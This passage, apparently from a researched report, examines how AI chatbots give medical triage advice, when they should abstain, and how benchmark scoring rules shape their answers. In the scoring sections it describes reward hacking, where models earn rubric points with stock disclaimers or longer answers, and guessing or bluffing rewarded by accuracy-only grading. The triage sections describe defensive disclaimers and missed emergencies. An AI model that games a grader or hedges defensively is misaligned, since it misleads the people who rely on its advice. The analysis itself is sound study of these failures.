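At the other extreme, the advisor can abstain and give no option. Abstaining spares people some bad advice, but it could also change how they treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's response and could change it.

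The AI gave one group advice on every question. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would help, and on two of the middle questions this group saw only "No advice available." The researchers had actually chosen these two questions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended answer.

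| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Felt expert in finance | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not feel expert | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "expert" group was the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, but the drop among people who did not feel expert could have been due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

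Abstaining mainly kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the AI's advice, rather than making them keener on it. On questions these participants had first answered wrongly, Wolczynski and colleagues found that acceptance before the first abstention was 61% in the group whose AI abstained and 57% in the group whose AI always gave advice. Afterwards, it was 67% in the first group but had fallen to 41% in the second. The AI's advice was good throughout, so bad recommendations could not have caused the fall.

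Wolczynski and colleagues think that repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement tires confident people. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale instead of 2.6, while the others reported no change. But the reduction in effort statistically explained only about 2 percentage points of the rise in acceptance, so most of the rise must have another cause, unless the scale measured effort poorly.

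One possible explanation is that the AI annoyed confident people by repeatedly correcting them for no benefit, and they stopped listening. On the two questions where it gave one group no advice, it told the other group to choose a different answer even if their own was equally good. The researchers found that self-rated experts who had faced more disagreement from the AI were no less likely to accept its later advice. But the study included only 115 self-rated experts across both groups, so it could have missed a modest effect.

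If the pattern holds, it suggests that an advisor should save its recommendations for when they could change what an expert does. The designers of ACAS X had a similar reason to reduce unnecessary alerts. The experiment probably understates one benefit of abstention, because it withheld good advice at random, while a real advisor would stay silent mainly when its advice was likely to be wrong. But participants could also take as long as they liked to answer, and they lost only the advice when the advisor was silent.

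If an advisor stays silent in an emergency, the person has to work out what to do alone. An experienced commander may manage this easily, but the friend in the restaurant would lose help just when she needs it, and might be slightly less inclined to take the next piece of advice. An unsure advisor can instead give a hedged answer. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied less on an AI that opened its answers with words such as "I'm not sure, but". For a novice with seconds to act, a hedged instruction is probably more useful than none.

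## Chatbots that tell people how urgently to seek care

A general chatbot can answer the same worried message with one instruction, a list of possible illnesses or a suggestion to see a doctor. Many of the people who consult it know little about medicine. Their greatest need is often triage, a judgement about how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means judging a case less urgent than it is, and over-triage means judging it more urgent.

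### Why people did no better with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to handle written medical scenarios as if they were at home. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever help they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

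When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

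The chatbots named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. People were left to choose among possible causes, much as they would have to choose among actions if given a list of options.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot's side of a conversation with a user | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
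| User's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Users therefore kept a relevant condition in little more than half of the conversations that mentioned one, and in fewer if some users thought of the condition themselves. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were relevant, barely more than the 34.0% expected if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

The table shows two failures. The drop between the first two rows suggests that users did not give the chatbot enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The larger drop, between the last two rows, is a failure to choose. About 72% of the relevant answers remained after the first step, and at most about half of those remained after the second. The comparison is rough because the researchers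 asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while some users may never have asked what was wrong.

A single recommendation could help users choose, but the chatbot still has to ask questions to get any missing information. Chatbots can also give different advice to users who provide nearly the same information. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

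If people had given the models every detail and followed their choice of action, they would have been right about 56% of the time instead of 43%, which still leaves many with the wrong advice. The experiment did not compare reply formats, so it cannot show how much of this gain would come from giving a single recommendation. It also used models from 2024, and its participants had no real symptoms and no deadline.

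### A clear recommendation that was clearly wrong

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test had no human users and required a single recommendation for each case. The researchers used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, comments from family or friends, and obstacles to getting care, which produced 960 responses.

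The prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The model also had to give a short explanation and a confidence score, and it had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), telling them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged the patient in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

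The 52% comes from only two scenarios. One was an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a later test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no under-triage in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would lower the rate to 17%. The friend in the restaurant would probably have got the right level of urgency, because ChatGPT Health always recognised anaphylaxis in the later test.

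The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide was starting to build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health identified this as a warning sign, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". An asthma patient who can no longer do that may have very little time left. If a plan has ordered steps, the sign for moving to the next step must appear early enough for that step to work, and losing the ability to speak in full sentences could come too late.

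The confidence scores would have done little to help a patient spot these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues told peer reviewers that stated confidence averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for incorrect ones. Among responses to the same case, they found that higher confidence did not reliably go with better accuracy.

In borderline cases, where doctors considered either of two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, the model departed from its usual recommendation in 13.3% of responses when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they did not. Of the 32 changed responses with such a comment, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. Across responses with and without comments, 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, only slightly more than half. In clear cases the comments had no significant effect, so they do not explain the missed emergencies.

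### Did the test create the errors?

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) also reports the objection that an earlier study, apparently the one by Bean and colleagues, used an older model and that OpenAI had since addressed some of the concerns.

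Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the first objection on other models. They began with an asthma case of their own. When GPT-5.2 had to choose a letter, it picked the emergency department in 4 of 25 trials. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care in all 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care by letter but recommended it in all 25 trials in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

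A second study used the original 60 cases with six models and got different results. The researchers rewrote each case as a message a patient might send, keeping the medical facts the same.

| Input and answer format | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four clear emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

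Given the same message from a patient, the models under-triaged emergencies far less often when they had to choose a lettered option than when they answered in free text. Part of this gap comes from scoring, so it is weaker evidence for making models commit than it first appears. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised same-day care, and the scale had no level for that between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that their design cannot fully separate what the models recommended from how the scale classified it.

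In 60% of the free-text answers to these emergencies, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report. A condition such as "Go now if your inhaler has stopped working" can help, because someone with asthma can check it at once. But a condition about blood gases is useless at home, and one about speaking in full sentences may delay the journey until the attack is severe.

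The comparison also makes the 52% look less typical. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four cases when they had no added comments, obstacles or changes of race and sex. But the asthma case remained difficult. With the original prompt, the six other models gave eight under-triaged responses, all to the version of that case without test results.

### A more cautious system, and newer models

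A system can avoid most missed emergencies by leaning towards urgent care. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that retrieves medical evidence before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergency responses and over-triaged 68.0% of the non-urgent ones. Comments from family or friends had no detectable effect.

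OpenEvidence gave no triage level in 65 responses, all of them to non-urgent or routine cases without test results. These abstentions were relatively safe, since no emergency patient would have been left without an answer. All of its missed emergencies were also in cases without test results, which most people at home don't have.

The comparison with ChatGPT Health covers only the same two emergency scenarios, and the tests took place at different times. Other studies have tested other models, but with different cases and scales:

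- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.
- *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models. They generally recognised cases that needed immediate hospital care but often confused routine appointments with home observation.
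- *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compares 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. GPT-5 was the only one that ever missed an emergency, although it was newer than most of the others. The set contained only two emergencies.

Together these results suggest that models recognise textbook emergencies well and have more trouble with illnesses that are still getting worse.

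### When is a disclaimer defensive?

Chatbots also warn about their own limits and advise users to see a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) examined how four models responded in July 2025 to 227 real questions from patients. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high.

Of the 908 responses, 97% advised seeing a professional, some only if the symptoms lasted or got worse. So at least 90% of the responses to low-urgency questions must have included this advice, although the raters considered online advice enough for these patients to start with. People can learn very little about their own case from a referral that nearly everyone gets.

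Urgent referrals were more informative. The models advised getting help urgently in about 5% of responses to low-urgency questions and 33% of responses to the rest. Only 4 of the 160 responses to high-urgency questions lacked an explicit referral. The study did not check whether the medical advice was accurate.

A disclaimer is defensive equivocation if it could not change what the person does. "This cannot replace professional advice" is usually an example. "I don't know what other medicines you take, so check with a pharmacist before adding ibuprofen" also admits a limit, but it gives the person a way to deal with it. A referral can also be defensive, as when someone with signs of a stroke is told to "consult a healthcare professional" but not where to go or how soon.

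General disclaimers may still do some good. Reis cites one study in which they had little effect on people's behaviour and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional. A warning that gets someone to a doctor they need has helped them, even if the company added it to avoid blame.

The position of the advice also matters, because a frightened person may not read to the end of a long response. Grok 3's responses averaged 785 words, more than three minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 215. Reis rated each response by the strongest advice anywhere in it, so an instruction to get urgent help counted the same whether it came first or last.

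Safeguards can also fail to appear. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a case in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking an overdose. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history. When the message also included normal test results, which did not make the patient any safer, the banner appeared in none of the 16 responses.

### Do chatbots settle on an answer too early?

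Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before considering others that fit. Some evidence suggests that chatbots do this, but it doesn't show how often overall. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the chatbot focused its answer on one term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research by McCoy and colleagues in which models often failed to revise clinical decisions when new evidence contradicted those decisions. The asthma responses fit this pattern because they noted a warning sign but still described the attack as moderate.

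More information does not always help. In two other conversations, a chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Tests in which the model can't ask questions can also make premature closure look more common than it is in normal use, because the model has to answer with the information it was given.

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tried to improve models' judgement with instructions based on how experts decide. One set had the AI follow Klein's recognition-primed model by matching the case to a typical one and imagining what would happen if it made the usual decision. The other had the AI form an interpretation, look for details that did not fit, and compare alternatives, which directly addresses premature closure.

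The researchers tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 real cases, ten times each.

| Instructions | Overall accuracy | Self-care cases | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 13.4% | 100% |
| Match to a typical case | 67.6% | 29.8% | 98% |
| Question the interpretation | 66.7% | 24.6% | 99% |

Most of the improvement came from the models telling more people that they could look after themselves. The instructions hardly helped GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the test. The study measured only the models' answers, not what people would do with them.

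Even a small rise in missed emergencies could outweigh the benefit. In this set of cases, the first kind of expert instruction would lead to about 47 fewer unnecessary appointments and about 0.9 more missed emergencies per 1,000 people. The change is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is less than about 53 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, and many people would consider it worse than that. But the estimate of missed emergencies comes from four wrong answers about two patients, so the true figure could be very different.

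### Three replies to a man's chest pain

A chatbot can be decisive without settling on a diagnosis. In another invented example, a woman in London writes that her 58-year-old husband has had a tight feeling across his chest for 20 minutes and is sweating. He says it is indigestion and doesn't want a fuss. The chatbot could reply in three ways.

| Version | Reply | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
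| Hedged list | Chest pain has many causes, including indigestion, muscle strain, anxiety and heart problems. You could try an antacid, let him rest, ring your GP or seek emergency care. I am not a doctor. | Decide which cause is likely and which action fits it, while her husband argues for the antacid |
| Premature diagnosis | This sounds like indigestion. Give him an antacid and see how he feels in an hour. | Give him the antacid and wait |
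| Commitment to the action | Call 999 now and ask for an ambulance. I can't tell what is causing this, and it may be harmless, but it could be his heart. Keep him still. If he collapses and isn't breathing normally, tell the call handler and start chest compressions. | Make the call and watch him |

Suppose the chatbot's probabilities are 45% for indigestion, 25% for a strained muscle or anxiety, 20% for a heart attack, 7% for a clot in the lungs and 3% for a torn aorta. The premature diagnosis of indigestion is a reasonable guess about the cause, but it is bad advice because the three dangerous causes add up to 30% and all require an ambulance.

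If p is the probability that he needs an ambulance, calling one is better when:

p × harm of waiting > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary ambulance

If waiting in a real emergency is 50 times as bad as calling an unnecessary ambulance, she should call when the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. If waiting is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. The chatbot estimates a 20% chance that her husband is having a heart attack, which is above both thresholds, so it can recommend calling with high confidence even though the cause is probably harmless. It would overstate the evidence if it told her that he was having a heart attack.

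The same calculation shows when to ask a question first. Knowing what he had for lunch might lower the 30% probability, but it could hardly bring the probability below the 2% threshold, so asking would only waste time. If the probability were close to the threshold, a quick question could be worth the delay.

The chatbot should commit only to actions that are appropriate for all the possible dangerous causes. Drugs that prevent or dissolve clots can help with a heart attack but can worsen bleeding from a torn aorta. The chatbot should therefore leave drug treatment to the call handler and the ambulance crew, who can ask more questions and examine the patient.

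The approach would also have suited the asthma patient. ChatGPT Health only needed to assess whether the risk of the attack getting worse was high enough to justify going to hospital, not whether the attack was moderate or severe.

Not every chest pain meets the test for calling an ambulance. If a healthy 20-year-old has a spot on the chest that hurts only when pressed, the day after a rugby match, the probability of a dangerous cause may be well under 2%. Telling that person to call an ambulance would be over-triage, and if a widely used chatbot told everyone with a sore chest to do so, ambulances would take longer to reach people having heart attacks.

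## Scoring rules that charge for errors, silence and long lists

Developers compare versions of a language model on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. The marking rule affects the advice people get, because developers tend to keep the versions that score well. Models that guess will score best if admitting doubt earns no points, and models that mention everything will score best if a checklist only adds points.

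### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored this way. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

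They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering pays when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

This holds when p is greater than t. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points. At 70% it is −0.20, so the model should abstain.

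The target has to be explicit because the penalty for errors determines whether a bold or a cautious model scores best. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adapt to each target, which Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration". Auditors can check this by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

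A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a rescaled version of the same rule. Models also have a default level of caution. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, given no target, was more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points, a penalty that may be suitable for a quiz but too small for a question about a drug dose.

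### What should silence cost?

Giving 0 points for abstaining assumes that silence does no harm. Suppose, as an illustration, that a grader for emergency advice charges 1 point for silence and still charges 3 for a wrong answer. Answering now pays when:

p − 3(1 − p) > −1

The threshold falls from 75% to 50%. In general, a penalty of s points for silence lowers the threshold from t to t − s(1 − t). If the penalty is 3 points, silence is as bad as a wrong answer and the model should always answer.

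The penalty for silence can be based on how well people do without advice. If a person acting alone is right with probability q, their expected score on the same scale is 4q − 3, which is −1 when q is 50%. Deducting 1 point for silence therefore amounts to assuming that people would be right half the time on their own. The advisor should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than they are.

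Time pressure raises the penalty for silence because people do worse alone when rushed. In the second logic-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, timers lowered unaided accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51, which raises the penalty on this scale from 0.36 points to 0.96. For an expert who would be right 90% of the time alone, silence should instead earn 0.6 points, and the advisor should speak only if it is more than 90% sure.

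These figures leave out the time people lose waiting for an advisor that then gives no answer, and they treat all wrong answers as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since errors vary in size and a model can also hedge or ask a question. But choosing a numerical penalty makes the value judgement visible, as it did when the designers of ACAS X set the penalty for an alert at a hundredth of the penalty for a near collision.

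### How HealthBench marks an answer

Medical advice usually contains more than one statement, so a grader needs to give more than one mark. OpenAI's HealthBench uses checklists for grading. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HealthBench to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They explain that physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. An AI model decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the answer's net points divided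 by the total positive points available. In a sample of 3,000 marked examples, the AI grader agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

One of HealthBench's seven themes is emergencies, where responses earn credit for sending people to care with appropriate urgency. The AI Overviews did so for 94.9% of 413 emergency-referral questions. Another theme covers uncertainty, where the main danger is false confidence about unsettled evidence. A third tests whether the model requests missing information.

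The checklists can also reward defensive hedging. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted HealthBench's criteria by type in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that safety disclaimers carried 18.6% of the weight. One such criterion is "Advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation." A model can earn these points with a stock sentence wherever the criterion applies.

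### Do surplus options lose points?

An extra option lowers an answer's score on HealthBench's checklists only if a physician anticipated it and wrote a criterion against it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the scoring weight rewards the presence of something, while 22.5% rewards avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than predicting every way it could go wrong.

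Suppose a checklist for the restaurant emergency gives 10 points for using the injector, 7 for calling 999 and 5 for laying the woman flat. The table shows two replies, each scored with and without an extra criterion that deducts 8 points for suggesting an antihistamine.

| Reply | No antihistamine criterion | With the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Use her injector now and call 999 | 77% | 77% |
| You could use the injector, give an antihistamine, call 999 or lay her flat | 100% | 64% |

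The option list scores higher unless the physician thought of antihistamines. A strict grader might not count "you could use the injector" as a recommendation, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI graders, especially weak ones, often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or just mentioned its topic.

Even with the extra criterion, the list scores 64%. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that good points can make up for bad ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) instead gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error. This removes the reward for including a dangerous suggestion among good ones, but someone still has to define the dangerous suggestions in advance. A general check for factual errors is a poor substitute. Agnoli and colleagues found that 28% of the AI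 Overviews that had passed one made a specific claim that physicians had marked as inaccurate or potentially harmful.

Short answers lose points mainly for what they leave out. The AI Overviews averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Even on accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points. Some of that content may have been important, but the score doesn't measure whether a reader would have noticed it in a longer answer.

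Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the effect of training a small model on similar checklists. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, and its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. AI judges that worked without the checklists found the new answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise, and rated them slightly lower overall (4.41 out of 7, down from 4.64). But in *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on a different set of health checklists gave answers about half as long as before.

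### Charging for length

OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, alongside a chatbot for medical staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. It adjusts scores for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, which on a 100-point scale is:

adjusted score = score − 2.94 × (characters − 2,000)/1,000

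The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, subtracts almost 3 points for each further 1,000 characters, and raises the score of a shorter answer. KMed-31B's developers also applied a steeper penalty, 7.84 points per 1,000 characters, to a set of difficult HealthBench conversations. With that penalty, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Based on these lengths, KMed-31B would have been about 3 points ahead without the penalty.

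A length penalty does little to shorten a list of options, because an option can be very brief. HealthBench Professional deducts about 0.3 points for a 100-character suggestion. In the invented checklist, laying the woman flat is worth 5 of the 22 points, or about 23 on a 100-point scale. Under this penalty, a model unsure what the checklist contained would raise its expected score by adding such a suggestion if it had more than about a 1.3% chance of earning those points.

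To reduce the length penalty, *MDIA* (2026) instructs its system of several AI agents to cut filler but never to drop drug doses, warning signs or "differential candidates" (possible diagnoses). The system's average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. The shorter answers are quicker to read, but the reader still has as many diagnoses to compare.

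### A price for each extra option

A grader could charge for the options themselves. As an illustration, suppose an answer earns 1 point if the right action is on the list, minus a fixed price for each option after the first. Adding an option raises the expected score by the probability that it is the right one, so it is worth adding only if that probability exceeds the price. If the advisor gives three possible actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the expected scores are:

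| Price per extra option | One option | Two options | Three options | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Three |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Two |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | One |

The penalty for listing an option can reflect the time the option takes to consider. If each option takes 20 seconds and a right action loses 0.5% of its value per second, the penalty should be roughly 0.10. If the action loses 1.5% per second, the penalty should be roughly 0.30. An advisor with the same beliefs in both cases should then offer three options in the slower emergency and only one option in the faster emergency.

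A similar problem arises in set-valued prediction, where a classifier can return several labels instead of one. The simplest rule divides the credit by the number of labels, so a pair that contains the right label earns 0.5. Someone who picked one of the two at random would earn the same on average. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) argued that a person who dislikes risk would prefer the pair to the gamble, and proposed utilities that give it 0.65 or 0.80. Under the same utilities, a set of three that contains the right label earns about 0.47 or 0.60.

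With the probabilities above, a single option scores 0.60. The pair scores 0.55 under the 0.65 version and 0.68 under the 0.80 version, so only the 0.80 version favours the pair. These utilities were designed for classifiers, and applying them to emergency advice is only an illustration. The extra credit makes most sense when someone can investigate both options before acting. A person with seconds to act may have to pick one at random, which makes the pair worth about 0.5, minus a penalty for the delay.

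A grader should not apply the penalty for extra options to an ordered plan. "Use the injector now, and use the second one if she is no better after five minutes" names two actions, but the friend doesn't have to choose between them. A fixed penalty also ignores the harm each option could do. Suggesting an unnecessary blanket would lose as many points as suggesting an antihistamine instead of adrenaline, although only the second mistake could kill someone.

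### Rating the harm of each action

The NOHARM benchmark, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions separately, with three ratings for each. They judged whether each action's benefits outweighed its harms, and how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor took an inappropriate action or missed an appropriate one.

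A model can therefore lose points for what it omits as well as for what it recommends. When two antibiotics are equally good, it only has to name one. If it names an acceptable choice but not the best one, the penalty is the difference in harm between the two. This avoids rewarding a model for listing every reasonable alternative.

Wu and colleagues tested 31 models, which each made between about 12 and 40 severely harmful errors across the 100 cases. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors and 50.2% of all harmful ones. They also scored an imaginary advisor that always offered reassurance and recommended no tests or treatment. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with 22% for the worst real model.

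Models recommended an average of between 5 and 14 actions per case, and this number had no clear relationship with how many harmful errors they made. But models that were very willing or very reluctant to recommend actions of uncertain value did worse on safety. Making GPT-5 more willing to recommend such actions improved its safety score, while doing the same to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already more willing, lowered it.

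NOHARM's patients often need several actions together, so these results are not evidence for option lists. Someone with a urinary infection may need a urine test, an antibiotic and advice about when to come back, and leaving one out is an error even if the other two are right. Most of the cases were also low-urgency outpatient problems, whereas in an emergency an advisor can often leave a later step until the person has finished the first.

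### A benchmark for urgency

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recommend the right level of urgency. It combines 914 cases from five sources, including HealthBench and the scenarios Ramaswamy and colleagues used to test ChatGPT Health. All the cases use the four levels of urgency from the ChatGPT Health test. Five emergency physicians, from a group of twenty, rated each case whose existing label did not fit this scale.

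Twelve models answered every case both by choosing a letter and by replying in their own words. An AI judge identified the main recommendation in each free-text reply, taking into account how direct and prominent it was. The table averages the models' results on the 527 cases with one clear answer.

| Format | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 70.6% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
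| Free text | 71.5% | 4.7% | 23.8% |

Free text scores slightly higher than the letter format on plain accuracy, even though it doubles the rate of under-triage. If under-triage is counted as more than about 1.07 times as bad as over-triage, the letter format scores higher. Few doctors would treat the two errors as equally bad, so the choice of scoring rule changes which format comes out ahead.

In emergencies, the free-text replies often began with a mild suggestion, such as contacting a doctor, and gave the reasons to seek emergency care only later. A checklist that credits emergency advice anywhere in a reply could give these replies full marks. AcuityBench's judge looks for the main recommendation, which is closer to what a frightened reader would act on. The judge is imperfect, but it agreed with two human raters at least as often as they agreed with each other.

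A model's score also depends on the mix of cases. Of the 250 clear cases from HealthBench, 188 were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would be right on 75% of them. Developers could mistake that for good judgement unless they also looked at over-triage.

Linzmayer and colleagues left another 217 cases out of the accuracy scores because the physicians disagreed too much about them. The models' answers to these cases generally clustered on one level more than the physicians' did. A single recommendation can still be reasonable in such cases, but scoring it against one "correct" level would partly reward luck.

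### Can a score show that a list helped?

These benchmarks all score the advice without measuring what people do with it. A critic could argue that only experiments with real users can show whether a list helped. The study by Bean and colleagues supports this view. Its chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when working alone but did not help people name one, and a checklist applied to the models' own answers would not have revealed that failure.

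The sepsis experiment also supports the critic. Doctors who always followed the single recommendation would have done about as well as doctors who always followed the list, so a test of the advice alone would have rated the two formats about equally. It took an experiment with doctors to suggest, though not prove, that the single recommendation leads to better choices.

The objection is weaker when the content of the advice is wrong. Researchers don't need a trial to know that an answer to the friend in the restaurant is bad if it doesn't mention adrenaline. They couldn't ethically give people bad advice in real emergencies to find out how many would follow it. Trials are also slow. By the time Bean and colleagues published their results, developers had replaced the models tested in the study. A developer choosing between dozens of versions of a model needs scores within days.

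User experiments can instead supply a scoring rule's penalties. Researchers can set the penalty for silence by measuring how often people act correctly without advice. They can set the penalty for long lists by measuring how much time and accuracy people lose with each extra option. Developers can then use those penalties to score thousands of answers. The participants would have to resemble the intended users and work under similar time pressure. Penalties based on doctors who take two minutes per case would be too low for a bystander who has ten seconds.

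## Training models to commit as far as their confidence warrants

Developers can use a score to choose between finished models, or as a reward during training, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that earn high rewards. A model can learn to bluff if the reward doesn't account for its confidence, or to say nothing if the reward doesn't account for what users lose when it doesn't answer. Developers publish guidance on how they want their models to behave, and the rewards are supposed to produce that behavior.

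### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidance, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version listed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are weak defaults that the context can override.

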